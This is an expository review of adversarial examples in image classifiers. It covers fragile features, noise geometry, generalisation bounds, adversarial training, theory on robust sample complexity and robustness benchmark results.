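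In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that changing the amount of superposition in small artificial models changed their robustness, and that training the models to be robust changed their superposition. For ResNet18, they report only the effect of robust training on superposition. It is therefore uncertain how much of the fragility of real networks is caused by superposition, and they note that researchers have not agreed on a basic mechanism.

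### Predictive but fragile features

The linear account explains how an attacker can exploit a network's weights, but not why training produces exploitable weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that it does so because fragile patterns help to predict the label. The paper defines a feature as a function *g* that assigns a number to each input. A feature is useful if *y* · *g*(*x*) is positive on average, where *x* is an input and *y* is its label, either +1 or −1. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to each input. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so a network will also learn features that are useful but not robust.

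To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong. For example, they might add a small perturbation to a picture of a dog so that a standard network answers "cat", then label the picture "cat", even though people still see a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. In one version, they picked the target label at random for each picture. In the other, they gave each class a fixed target, so all dogs might be labeled "cat". They used CIFAR10 and a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

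| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR10. The result for fixed targets is more striking, because a network that had learned from the visible shapes would label every dog in the test set as a cat. The new network must have learned a good deal from the perturbations, and what it learned also applies to unaltered images.

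On this more specific explanation, attacks transfer because separately trained networks pick up the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. In related work, *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wang and Farnia, 2022) found that attacks transferred better when they were designed on a network that generalised better.

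Several replies tested how much the experiment proves. A perturbation could also contain faint traces of robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR10 images using only ten provably robust features. With random targets, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test set, so robust features explain part of that result. With fixed targets it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so Goh considers it plausible that fragile features account for most of the accuracy there.

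Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was merely copying the old one through its labels. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that copying would help on ordinary images only if the copied features were predictive there, which is what the original team had claimed. This seems right to me for the fixed-target result, though it leaves open what the features are.

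*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features respond to small details that people also see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that fragile features are much less useful to networks that learn from images without labels, which suggests that their usefulness depends on how a network is trained.

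Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples involve no such features. He searched for perturbations that fool one network while ten others, trained in the same way, still give the right answer. These perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for a standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with these perturbations, the resulting network scored 2.5% on ordinary test images, because it had learned to associate the visible shapes with the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such "bugs" exist but argue that fixing them would not be enough, since the fragile features would remain.

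Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each kind is. For every adversarial example, they checked whether it also changed the output of four other networks that differed only in their random starting point. If it did, they took the perturbation to have altered a real feature of the data. Otherwise, they counted it as a bug. On ordinary networks, a sizeable share of the smallest successful perturbations were bugs, while most of the larger ones used fragile features. Bugs were also easier to undo. After random flips, crops, rotations or colour changes, the network returned to the original label about 86% of the time for examples designed not to transfer to other networks, but only 4.5% of the time for examples from a standard attack.

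In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues also altered training images to keep only the features used by a robust network, and ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust classifier. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated this with perturbations of 8/255, robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, which trains a network directly on perturbed inputs. They found that the altered images still contained fragile features.

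### Errors under random noise

Random noise rarely fools a network, but even a low error rate under noise implies that there are errors nearby. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a flat decision boundary at distance *d* from an image. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input number. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The error rate under noise is therefore μ = Φ(−*d*/σ), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below *z*. Solving for the distance gives

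*d* = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away. The formula doesn't include the number of inputs, *n*, but the noise has a typical length of σ√*n*, or about 39 for an image with 150,528 numbers. A network can therefore classify 99% of images correctly with noise of that length added and still be wrong about an image only 0.23 away, less than a hundredth of the noise's length.

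Real decision boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and then searched for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to those the formula gives for a flat boundary. In one ImageNet example, noise of length 31 caused a panda to be classified as a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and the search found one at 0.189. The search also found an error of another class at 0.024, so applying the formula to one wrong class can overstate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

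The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* does not assume a flat boundary, but it applies to the noisy images rather than the clean one. If a classifier errs on a fraction μ < 1/2 of the noisy images, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the error set. This distance is largest when the boundary is flat. Even with heavy noise of σ = 0.6, it could exceed 5 only if the error rate were below 10⁻¹⁵, and a change of length 5 can be almost imperceptible in an ImageNet picture. Other theorems use similar geometry to show that no classifier can be robust on certain input distributions.

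The clean image can be much further from an error than the noisy ones. In the example with σ = 0.1, suppose the classifier errs only on inputs more than 38.96 away from the clean image. About 1% of noisy images lie that far out, so the error rate is the same as before, and a typical noisy image is only 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires. Whether errors under noise imply adversarial examples for clean images therefore depends on the shape of the boundary, and Ford and colleagues could check this only by experiment. They found an exception in an MNIST network trained to resist small perturbations. It withstood them well, but its accuracy under noise of σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network.

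This geometry explains why a small designed change can succeed where large random ones usually fail, but not why networks err under noise or why two networks would err in the same places. Shared fragile features better explain why the errors overlap.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examine how much of the input space a network assigns to each class. They started from images of pure noise and adjusted the pixels until a CIFAR10 network classified them as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas natural images of one class varied substantially in only about 10. A second measure, which estimates how many numbers are needed to describe a position within the set, gave at least 500 for the adjusted images and about 20 for natural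 ones. They argue that if the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, any picture of a dog is likely to be close to it.

The starting images already varied in every direction, and the search stopped as soon as the network was confident, so some of that variation was bound to remain. Even so, across 18 networks, a lower measured dimension went with higher robust accuracy. But Salvatore and colleagues' mathematical model, which treats each region as an ellipsoid, gives longer distances than those of real attacks. In the model, the average squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region gains dimensions. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, roughly four times the length of a change of 8/255 to every number in the image.

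## Does this fragility undermine generalisation?

Adversarial examples suggest a sceptical argument about how networks behave on unseen inputs:

1. A classifier can generalise from a sample only if it gives nearby inputs the same answer.
2. Neural networks change their answer over distances far smaller than those between training examples.
3. Good test results are therefore no reason to trust a network on inputs that nobody has tried.

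Szegedy and colleagues came close to this argument when they found adversarial examples in deep networks. Their main result, they wrote, was that "the smoothness assumption that underlies many kernel methods does not hold". They were puzzled that a network could generalise well and still fail on images that look just like ordinary ones. They suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare but dense, like the rational numbers. Any number between 0 and 1 has fractions as close to it as you like, yet a number drawn uniformly at random from that range is a fraction with probability zero. In the same way, nearly every test image could have an adversarial example close by even if almost no test image is one. Szegedy and colleagues didn't know how rare adversarial examples are in practice.

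### What a test score implies

Estimating a classifier's risk from fresh test inputs requires no assumptions about the classifier, such as smoothness. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary network that correctly classified 93.8% of CIFAR10's 10,000 test images. By Hoeffding's inequality, the network's risk is at most about 7.4% with 95% confidence, provided that nobody used the test images to train or choose it. An attack that changed each colour value by at most 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 0%.

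The attack does not invalidate the estimate, because risk depends on how often misclassified inputs occur, not on how close they are to other inputs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, point out that a classifier can have adversarial examples and still generalise in the ordinary sense, as long as the total probability of those examples is small.

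Generalisation does not require smoothness in theory either. The bounds based on finite classes, VC dimension and short descriptions do not assume it, so they also apply to a classifier that checks whether the number of white pixels is odd, even though changing a single pixel can change its answer.

In practice, making a network smoother doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Yang and colleagues measured how steeply each network's outputs could change within the attack's range. The smoothest of their main CIFAR10 networks, trained to resist attacks, was about 33 times less steep than the ordinary one. But its test accuracy was only 84.5%, which was 14.5 percentage points below its training accuracy. The ordinary network's gap was 6.2 points. Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, found that stronger training against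 attacks narrowed the gap between training and test loss but also lowered ordinary accuracy. They think smoothing pulls the scores of different classes closer together, so more images end up slightly on the wrong side of a decision boundary.

### A perfect fit to noisy labels

Even nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from nearby examples and so seem to be the best case for the sceptic's first premise, need the true labels to vary smoothly but not the learned function. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) proved this in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* for data with noisy labels, where the same input can receive either of two labels. The best possible classifier for such data picks the more probable label for each input and still errs whenever the less probable one comes up.

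One of their rules takes a weighted vote among the training examples nearest to an input. An example's weight grows without limit as the input approaches it, so the rule reproduces every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. If each weight is 1 divided by the distance, and an input has 20 correctly labelled neighbours at a distance of about 1 and one mislabelled neighbour, the mislabelled example outweighs the other 20 only when it is less than 0.05 away. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.05 has about 10⁻¹³ of the volume of a ball of radius 1, so a random input almost never lands that close to the mislabelled example.

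The risk of this rule approaches the best possible as the sample grows, provided the number of voting neighbours grows with it at a suitable rate. The regions where it errs become negligible in total, but they also spread throughout the input space. If the space is divided into 1,000 equally probable cells and 1% of labels are wrong, two million training examples will put about 20 wrong labels in each cell on average. The chance that at least one cell has none is about two in a million, so every input almost certainly shares a cell with a point that the rule gets wrong.

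With more data, the cells can be made smaller. Belkin and colleagues consider classifiers that fit their training data exactly and approach the best possible risk, when every input has some chance of a wrong label. They prove that for any distance, however short, a large enough sample will very probably leave an error within that distance of every possible input. The errors are rare but close to every input, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested for neural networks.

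The proof that the risk approaches the optimum assumes that the true probability of each label changes gradually from one input to the next. The learned function doesn't change gradually, since it jumps to the wrong answer around each mislabelled example. The first premise of the sceptical argument is tempting because it is easy to confuse smoothness in the world with smoothness in the learned function.

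The theorem proves that a classifier can have near-optimal risk and still have adversarial examples near every input. It does not explain why image networks are fragile, because it relies on wrong labels and on a sample large enough to fill the input space. No sample of images comes close to filling a space of thousands of dimensions.

### Two concentric spheres

This combination can occur without mislabelled data. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task in which every label is correct. The inputs are random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere each point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million new points, so with 95% confidence its risk is below 1.5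 in ten million.

They then searched for errors by starting from a random point, moving in the direction that raised the network's loss, and returning to the same sphere after each step. Every point they reached was therefore a possible input with the same true label as the starting point. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

Random points on that sphere are much further apart. Among 10,000 of them, the closest pair was 1.25 apart. Even with about 25 million training points on the inner sphere, a new point is typically about 1.2 from the nearest one. The network's answers change over a small fraction of the distance between examples, as the sceptic says, yet its risk is still tiny. Nearby training examples can't explain its accuracy, because there aren't any.

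In high dimensions, a set with very little probability can still be close to almost every point. Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a classifier errs on a fraction μ of the inner sphere in *n* dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √*n*,

whatever kind of classifier it is. For *n* = 500, that is 0.10 when the error rate is 1% and 0.23 when it is one in ten million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the greatest possible average distance.

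A simpler network shows why random tests can miss errors. It squares each of the 500 coordinates (after a rotation), multiplies each square by a learned coefficient and compares the total with 1. It classifies every point correctly if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all the coefficients were in this range. After training on one million, more than half were outside it, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. A random point's length is spread over all the coordinates, so the errors from coefficients that are too high and too low largely cancel out. An attacker can move the point so that more of its length falls on the coordinates with the worst coefficients.

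### Is the task at fault?

If some pictures of cats and dogs were almost identical, any accurate classifier would have to change its answer over tiny distances. Yang and colleagues checked whether images with different labels are ever that close by measuring how far images are from the nearest image with a different label. They defined distance as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

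| Dataset | Usual limit on perturbations | Smallest distance between differently labelled training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a differently labelled training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Differently labelled images were always at least three times as far apart as the usual limit on perturbations, once a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels were left out of SVHN and ImageNet.

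When classes are separated in this way, a smooth and accurate classifier exists. Suppose every possible cat picture is at least 2*r* from every possible dog picture. A classifier can score each image by its distance to the nearest dog picture minus its distance to the nearest cat picture, and answer "cat" if the score is positive. Every cat picture then scores at least 2*r*, because its distance to the nearest cat picture is zero. Changing the image by less than *r* changes each distance by less than *r*, so the score stays positive and the answer remains "cat". For CIFAR10, *r* would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on such changes.

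Gilmer and colleagues also found that on MNIST, unlike on the spheres, a standard network's errors are closer to typical digits than its error rate requires. The network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, and its errors were on average 1.3 away in Euclidean distance. They then constructed a set of inputs that contains about 1% of the digits but is 6.59 from a typical digit. A classifier that erred only on this set would be wrong about as often as the standard network, but its errors would be much farther away.

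The sceptic's second premise is therefore true, but it describes the functions that networks learn rather than the tasks. Yang and colleagues measured finite samples, however, so closer pairs may exist, although they must be rare if none turned up in the test sets. Separation is also a fairly weak condition, because two images count as 0.2 apart as soon as one colour value differs by a fifth of its range.

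Even when a robust classifier exists, learning algorithms may be unable to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any sample size there is a family of tasks, each with a classifier that has 100% robust accuracy, on which every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%. Yet one algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy, because the sign of one coordinate matches the label in every task. The sample therefore contains enough information to classify fresh inputs perfectly, but not enough to do so when those inputs are attacked.

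### Bounds that contain the Lipschitz constant

The sceptical argument does apply to bounds whose proofs rely on the network's smoothness. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, derived one from the *margin*, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every γ > 0, the risk is at most the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less, plus a term of order

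‖*X*‖ · *R* · ln *W* / (γ*n*) + √( ln(1/δ) / *n* ).

Here ‖*X*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs, and *W* is the width of the widest layer, or the number of input values if that is larger. The complexity *R* is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants multiplied by a correction factor that also depends on the weights. The product alone is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The formula leaves out constants and further logarithms.

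The Lipschitz constant appears in the bound because the proof replaces the infinite class of networks with a finite list, chosen so that every network's outputs are close to those of some network on the list. Rounding the weights of an early layer introduces an error that later layers can magnify, so steeper networks need finer rounding and a longer list. A large margin offsets this, because small errors in the scores then don't change the answer. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that margins are meaningful only relative to the size of the weights. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing any answer, but it also doubles *R*.

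For large networks, the resulting bound is too large to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues calculated a Lipschitz bound for each layer of AlexNet, and the product of these bounds is about 790,000, even without the normalisation layers. Suppose there are a million training images, each with Euclidean norm 100. Then ‖*X*‖/*n* is 0.1, and the first term is about 79,000/γ before the logarithm and the correction factor are included. To bring it below 1, the correct class would have to outscore every other class by more than about 79,000.

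Part of the problem is that the product can greatly overstate how steep a network is. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, cite earlier measurements in which it was too large by factors ranging from 100 to more than 10²⁰. They give an example with two units. The first multiplies its input by 1,000, and the second multiplies the first's output by −1,000. Each unit outputs its result, or zero if the result is negative. The product is a million, but the second unit's result is never positive, so its output is always zero and the true Lipschitz constant is zero.

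However, adversarial examples also limit how small the true Lipschitz constant can be. If the correct class leads by γ and a change of length ε removes that lead, the constant must be at least 0.7γ/ε. Suppose there are 50,000 training images of length 30, and a change of length 0.1 can flip the answer on each. Even with the exact constant, the first term of the bound is then at least 0.94 before the logarithm and the correction factor. For AlexNet's eight layers, the correction factor alone is more than 22. Calculating the Lipschitz constant more accurately would therefore not make the bound useful for a network this fragile.

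Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky used their bound for comparisons rather than as a guarantee. During training on CIFAR10, the network's Lipschitz constant kept growing after the gap between training and test error had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed the growth. Margins scaled by this constant were also smaller for random labels than for true ones. *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (2022) later showed, by training networks to reach chosen margins, that larger scaled margins can go with either better or worse generalisation. The scaled margin is therefore not the reliable measure of generalisation that the earlier comparisons suggested.

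Other bounds based on the size, or norm, of the weights have had the same problem. Earlier in 2017, Dziugaite and Roy turned to PAC-Bayes bounds after finding that leading norm-based bounds were vacuous for networks trained in practice. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) reports that norm-based bounds are still often vacuous for networks with more parameters than training examples. It gives a bound that is non-vacuous for such networks if they have a single hidden layer. The bound depends on how far each hidden unit's incoming weights moved during training, multiplied by the size of the unit's outgoing weights.

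A vacuous bound is not evidence that a network generalises badly. A test set or a compression bound may still give a good deal of information about how well it generalises.

### Inputs that someone chooses

The argument is also strong whenever an adversary picks the inputs. If the sphere network's risk is below 1.5 in ten million, finding an error by drawing random points would take more than six million attempts on average. The search took at most 1,000 steps from a random starting point. Similarly, an attacker who can get any harmful prompt past a safety classifier by changing it slightly succeeds every time, however rarely the classifier fails on ordinary users' prompts.

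A test score is therefore good evidence for a distributional guarantee, but it can't establish a local or regional one. Of the two simpler sphere networks, the one trained on a million points had a perfect score on 20 million random tests, but it was still wrong on some points of the spheres. The one trained on 50 million points was correct on every point of both spheres, so it would have had a perfect score on any test. Inspecting the networks' coefficients revealed this difference.

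## Can a network be trained to resist small changes?

Ordinary training does not penalise a network for errors on inputs that merely lie close to the training examples. *Adversarial training* adds this penalty by replacing each training example with the worst nearby version that a search can find. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

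min over θ of E [ max over permitted δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *y* for the label of *x*, *L* for the loss and δ for the perturbation. Inside the brackets, an attacker picks the perturbation that raises the loss most. The developer then picks the weights that minimize the average of these worst-case losses.

### One training step

Finding the exact worst perturbation takes too long for a large network, so developers approximate it by *projected gradient ascent*. The search starts from a random point within the permitted range and repeats the step

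*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sign of the gradient of *L* at *x*ₜ ).

This applies the fast gradient sign method several times with a smaller step size α. The projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. For CIFAR10, Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of up to eight brightness levels and took seven steps of two levels each. A colour value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the search starts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, it rises to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The search updates all 3,072 values at once and recomputes the gradient after every step.

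Next, training adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on the perturbed image, which keeps its original label. This update treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies doing so if the loss is smooth and the search has found the perturbation that maximises it. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily during training.

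Their CIFAR10 network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Resistance depended on both the strength of the search used in training and the size of the network. Networks trained on single-step perturbations of this size resisted those but failed against longer searches. Small MNIST networks trained against the multi-step search gave the same answer for every image, even though ordinary training made them accurate. A decision boundary that keeps its distance from every example can be much more complicated than one that only separates the examples.

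### Robust learning can need more data

Schmidt and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network could fit CIFAR10's training images even under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower. They suspected that the dataset was too small, and proved that in a simple model, robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning.

In their model, each input is a list of *d* numbers. Inputs of one class scatter around an unknown centre *v*, and those of the other class around −*v*, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every number. The centre *v* has length √*d*, so its entries have a typical size of 1, and σ is a constant times *d*^(1/4). Each number gives only weak evidence of the class, but the evidence accumulates across all *d* numbers. One labelled example is enough to build a good linear classifier, which uses the example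 as its weights (with the signs reversed if it comes from the second class).

Suppose *d* is 10,000, every entry of *v* is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. A fresh input from the first class scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier errs on fewer than one input in 1,000. An attacker who can change every number by 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Because the weights are noisy, their average absolute value is about 4.1, so the attack lowers the score by about 10,200 and the classifier errs on roughly half of all inputs. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights, so the attack lowers the score by only 5,400 and the robust error is about 0.03%.

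With *n* examples, the noise in each weight is σ/√*n*, and the attack becomes harmless once εσ/√*n* is small. This requires a number of examples proportional to ε²σ², which is ε²√*d* in this model. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples suffice, and that no algorithm can succeed with fewer than about ε²√*d* / ln *d*. Below that number, the expected robust error is close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer. Ordinary learning needs only one example however large *d* is, but robust learning at a fixed ε needs about ten times as many examples when *d* grows a hundredfold.

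The number of extra training examples needed for robustness depends on the data. In a second model, every number in an input is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 removes small perturbations and does not need the extra data. This may be why networks reached high robust accuracy much earlier on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, than on CIFAR10.

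### Robust learners may have to leave the class

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that if a class of classifiers has finite VC dimension, which is enough for ordinary learning, it can also be learned robustly, whatever perturbations are permitted. However, the learner may have to be *improper*, meaning that it outputs a classifier outside the class.

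A simplified version of the counterexample shows why. It has 3*m* inputs that lie far apart and are all harmless. Each classifier in the class answers "harmless" everywhere except at *m* flaws, one close to each of *m* of these inputs. There is one classifier for every choice of *m* inputs, and no two share a flaw, so the class has VC dimension one. If only 2*m* of the inputs ever occur, the classifier whose flaws are all near the other *m* has zero robust error.

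A learner that has seen *m* of the inputs can reject every classifier with a flaw near them. The flaws of any remaining classifier lie near *m* of the 2*m* unseen inputs, and the learner can't tell from the sample which half of those inputs occur. On average, *m*/2 of the flaws will lie near inputs that do occur, so the robust error is one quarter. A larger sample would solve the problem for a given *m*, but a single class can contain such a construction for every *m*, so no sample size is always enough. However, a majority vote of any three classifiers, which is not itself a member of the class, has no flaws because no point fools more than one of them.

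Montasser and colleagues' general method also takes a vote. It fits classifiers to small subsets of the sample and combines them so that the vote is right on every permitted perturbation of every training example. A limited number of examples determines the vote, so a kind of compression bound applies. The bound proves that a finite number of examples is enough, but it assumes that the learner can find classifiers with no robust errors on the subsets. For neural networks, gradient ascent only approximates a solution to that problem.

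The number of examples the proof requires grows roughly with the VC dimension multiplied by the *dual VC dimension*, which is the same measure with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged. For linear classifiers the two are of similar size, but the dual can be exponentially larger. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) still describes the required sample as sometimes exponential in the VC dimension. A better bound exists when each input has at most *k* permitted perturbations. An earlier result required a sample that grew with *k* ln *k*, and Montasser and colleagues reduced this to roughly ln *k*. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR10 image can change by up to eight brightness levels, *k* can be 17 to the power 3,072, but ln *k* is only about 8,700.

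### Smooth fitting takes many parameters

Robustness may also require larger networks. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with *p* parameters that fits *n* noisy examples of *d* numbers each. They prove that, with high probability, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

√( *nd* / *p* ),

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how closely the model fits the noise. About *n* parameters are enough to fit the data, but fitting it with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with *n* or *d* takes about *nd*.

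The proof resembles the counting argument for finite classes. Suppose the labels are coin flips between +1 and −1, and take one function with Lipschitz constant *L*, fixed in advance. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function is nearly constant over most inputs, a property called *isoperimetry*. The function is therefore near +1 or near −1 on at most about an exp(−*d*/*L*²) share of inputs, whichever share is smaller. The probability that it fits all *n* labels is then at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). For any of *N* such functions to have a good chance of fitting, ln *N* must be at least about *nd*/*L*². A model with *p* parameters behaves like a finite list of functions with ln *N* close to *p*, and solving for *L* gives the law.

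For CIFAR10, *nd* is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The network that fitted random labels has 1.65 million parameters, about 93 times fewer. If the law held exactly, with all constants equal to 1, the network's Lipschitz constant would be at least 9.6 (for inputs scaled to a typical length of 1).

The law rests on several assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that for functions that are not too steep, this gives much stronger bounds in high dimensions than Hoeffding's inequality.
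- The labels contain noise, and the model's squared error on the training data is below the noise level. Without noise, even a small class might contain a smooth function that fits perfectly.
- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not enormous. Bubeck and Sellke prove that networks with three layers can escape the law if their weights are unlimited. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) takes up the two-layer case, which they had left open.

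The right value of *d* for photographs is unclear, because they vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. If *d* is 40, one estimate of ImageNet's effective dimension, *nd* for CIFAR10 would be only 2 million. Bubeck and Sellke suggest, in a calculation they call highly speculative, that robust ImageNet models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. The law also concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant, not robust error on fresh inputs. It gives the size necessary for a smooth fit, but a network of that size can still be fragile.

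### Robust overfitting

One way to avoid the law's conclusion is to stop training before the network fits the noise, and this helps in practice. With ordinary training, developers can usually continue long after a network fits its training data without increasing its test error. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this does not hold for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the robust test error fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the size of the weight updates, then rose to 51.4% while the robust training error kept falling. The same happened on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

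| Dataset | Limit on each colour value | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The lowest errors are slightly too low, because Rice and colleagues used the test images to find the best point in training. But by the finite-class bound, with 95% confidence, choosing among 200 saved versions of a network on 10,000 test images understates the error by at most about two points, which can't explain a difference of eight points.

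With early stopping, the original method performed as well as TRADES, a newer method with a reported robust error of 43.4%. Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping could match nearly all the recent progress in adversarial training. Changing the size of the network did not prevent the overfitting. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that if the classes are well separated, some sufficiently large networks have almost no robust training error and also do well on new inputs under attack. The proof does not show that training finds these networks.

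### The best scores so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its top CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered test images and 73.71% of attacked ones, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026) still gave 74% as the state of the art. RobustBench's top CIFAR-100 model correctly classifies 75.22% of unaltered images and 42.66% of attacked ones.

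Robust models also do worse on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinarily trained networks. The 98 in the main CIFAR10 category averaged 87.5% accuracy on unaltered images, about 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The top robust model scores nearly 6 points below the best ordinary network, which reaches 99.5%, and loses another 20 points under attack.

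In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained that model on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as in CIFAR10's training set. This took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also trained many smaller networks and fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. Larger networks and more or better data raise robust accuracy, as the theory of robust learning would suggest, but the curves level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. The forecast assumes current methods, so a better training algorithm or network design could change it.

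The remaining 10% may reflect a flaw in the benchmark rather than in the networks. In a small study, people's answers also matched the original labels on only about 90% of the attacked images. Some of the perturbations had changed what the picture seemed to show. The benchmark scores answers against the original labels, so a network that agreed with people about these pictures would be marked wrong. The classes in CIFAR10 are widely separated, but an image can still become ambiguous without coming close to any other image in the dataset.

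Scaling may help less with text. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research in which larger language models were not consistently more robust.

### A failed search is not a proof

An attack can fail to find a misclassified image within the permitted range even when one exists. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy for the test images, while certified accuracy is a lower limit. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper on training networks for provable robustness, notes that accuracy under AutoAttack can never be below certified accuracy.

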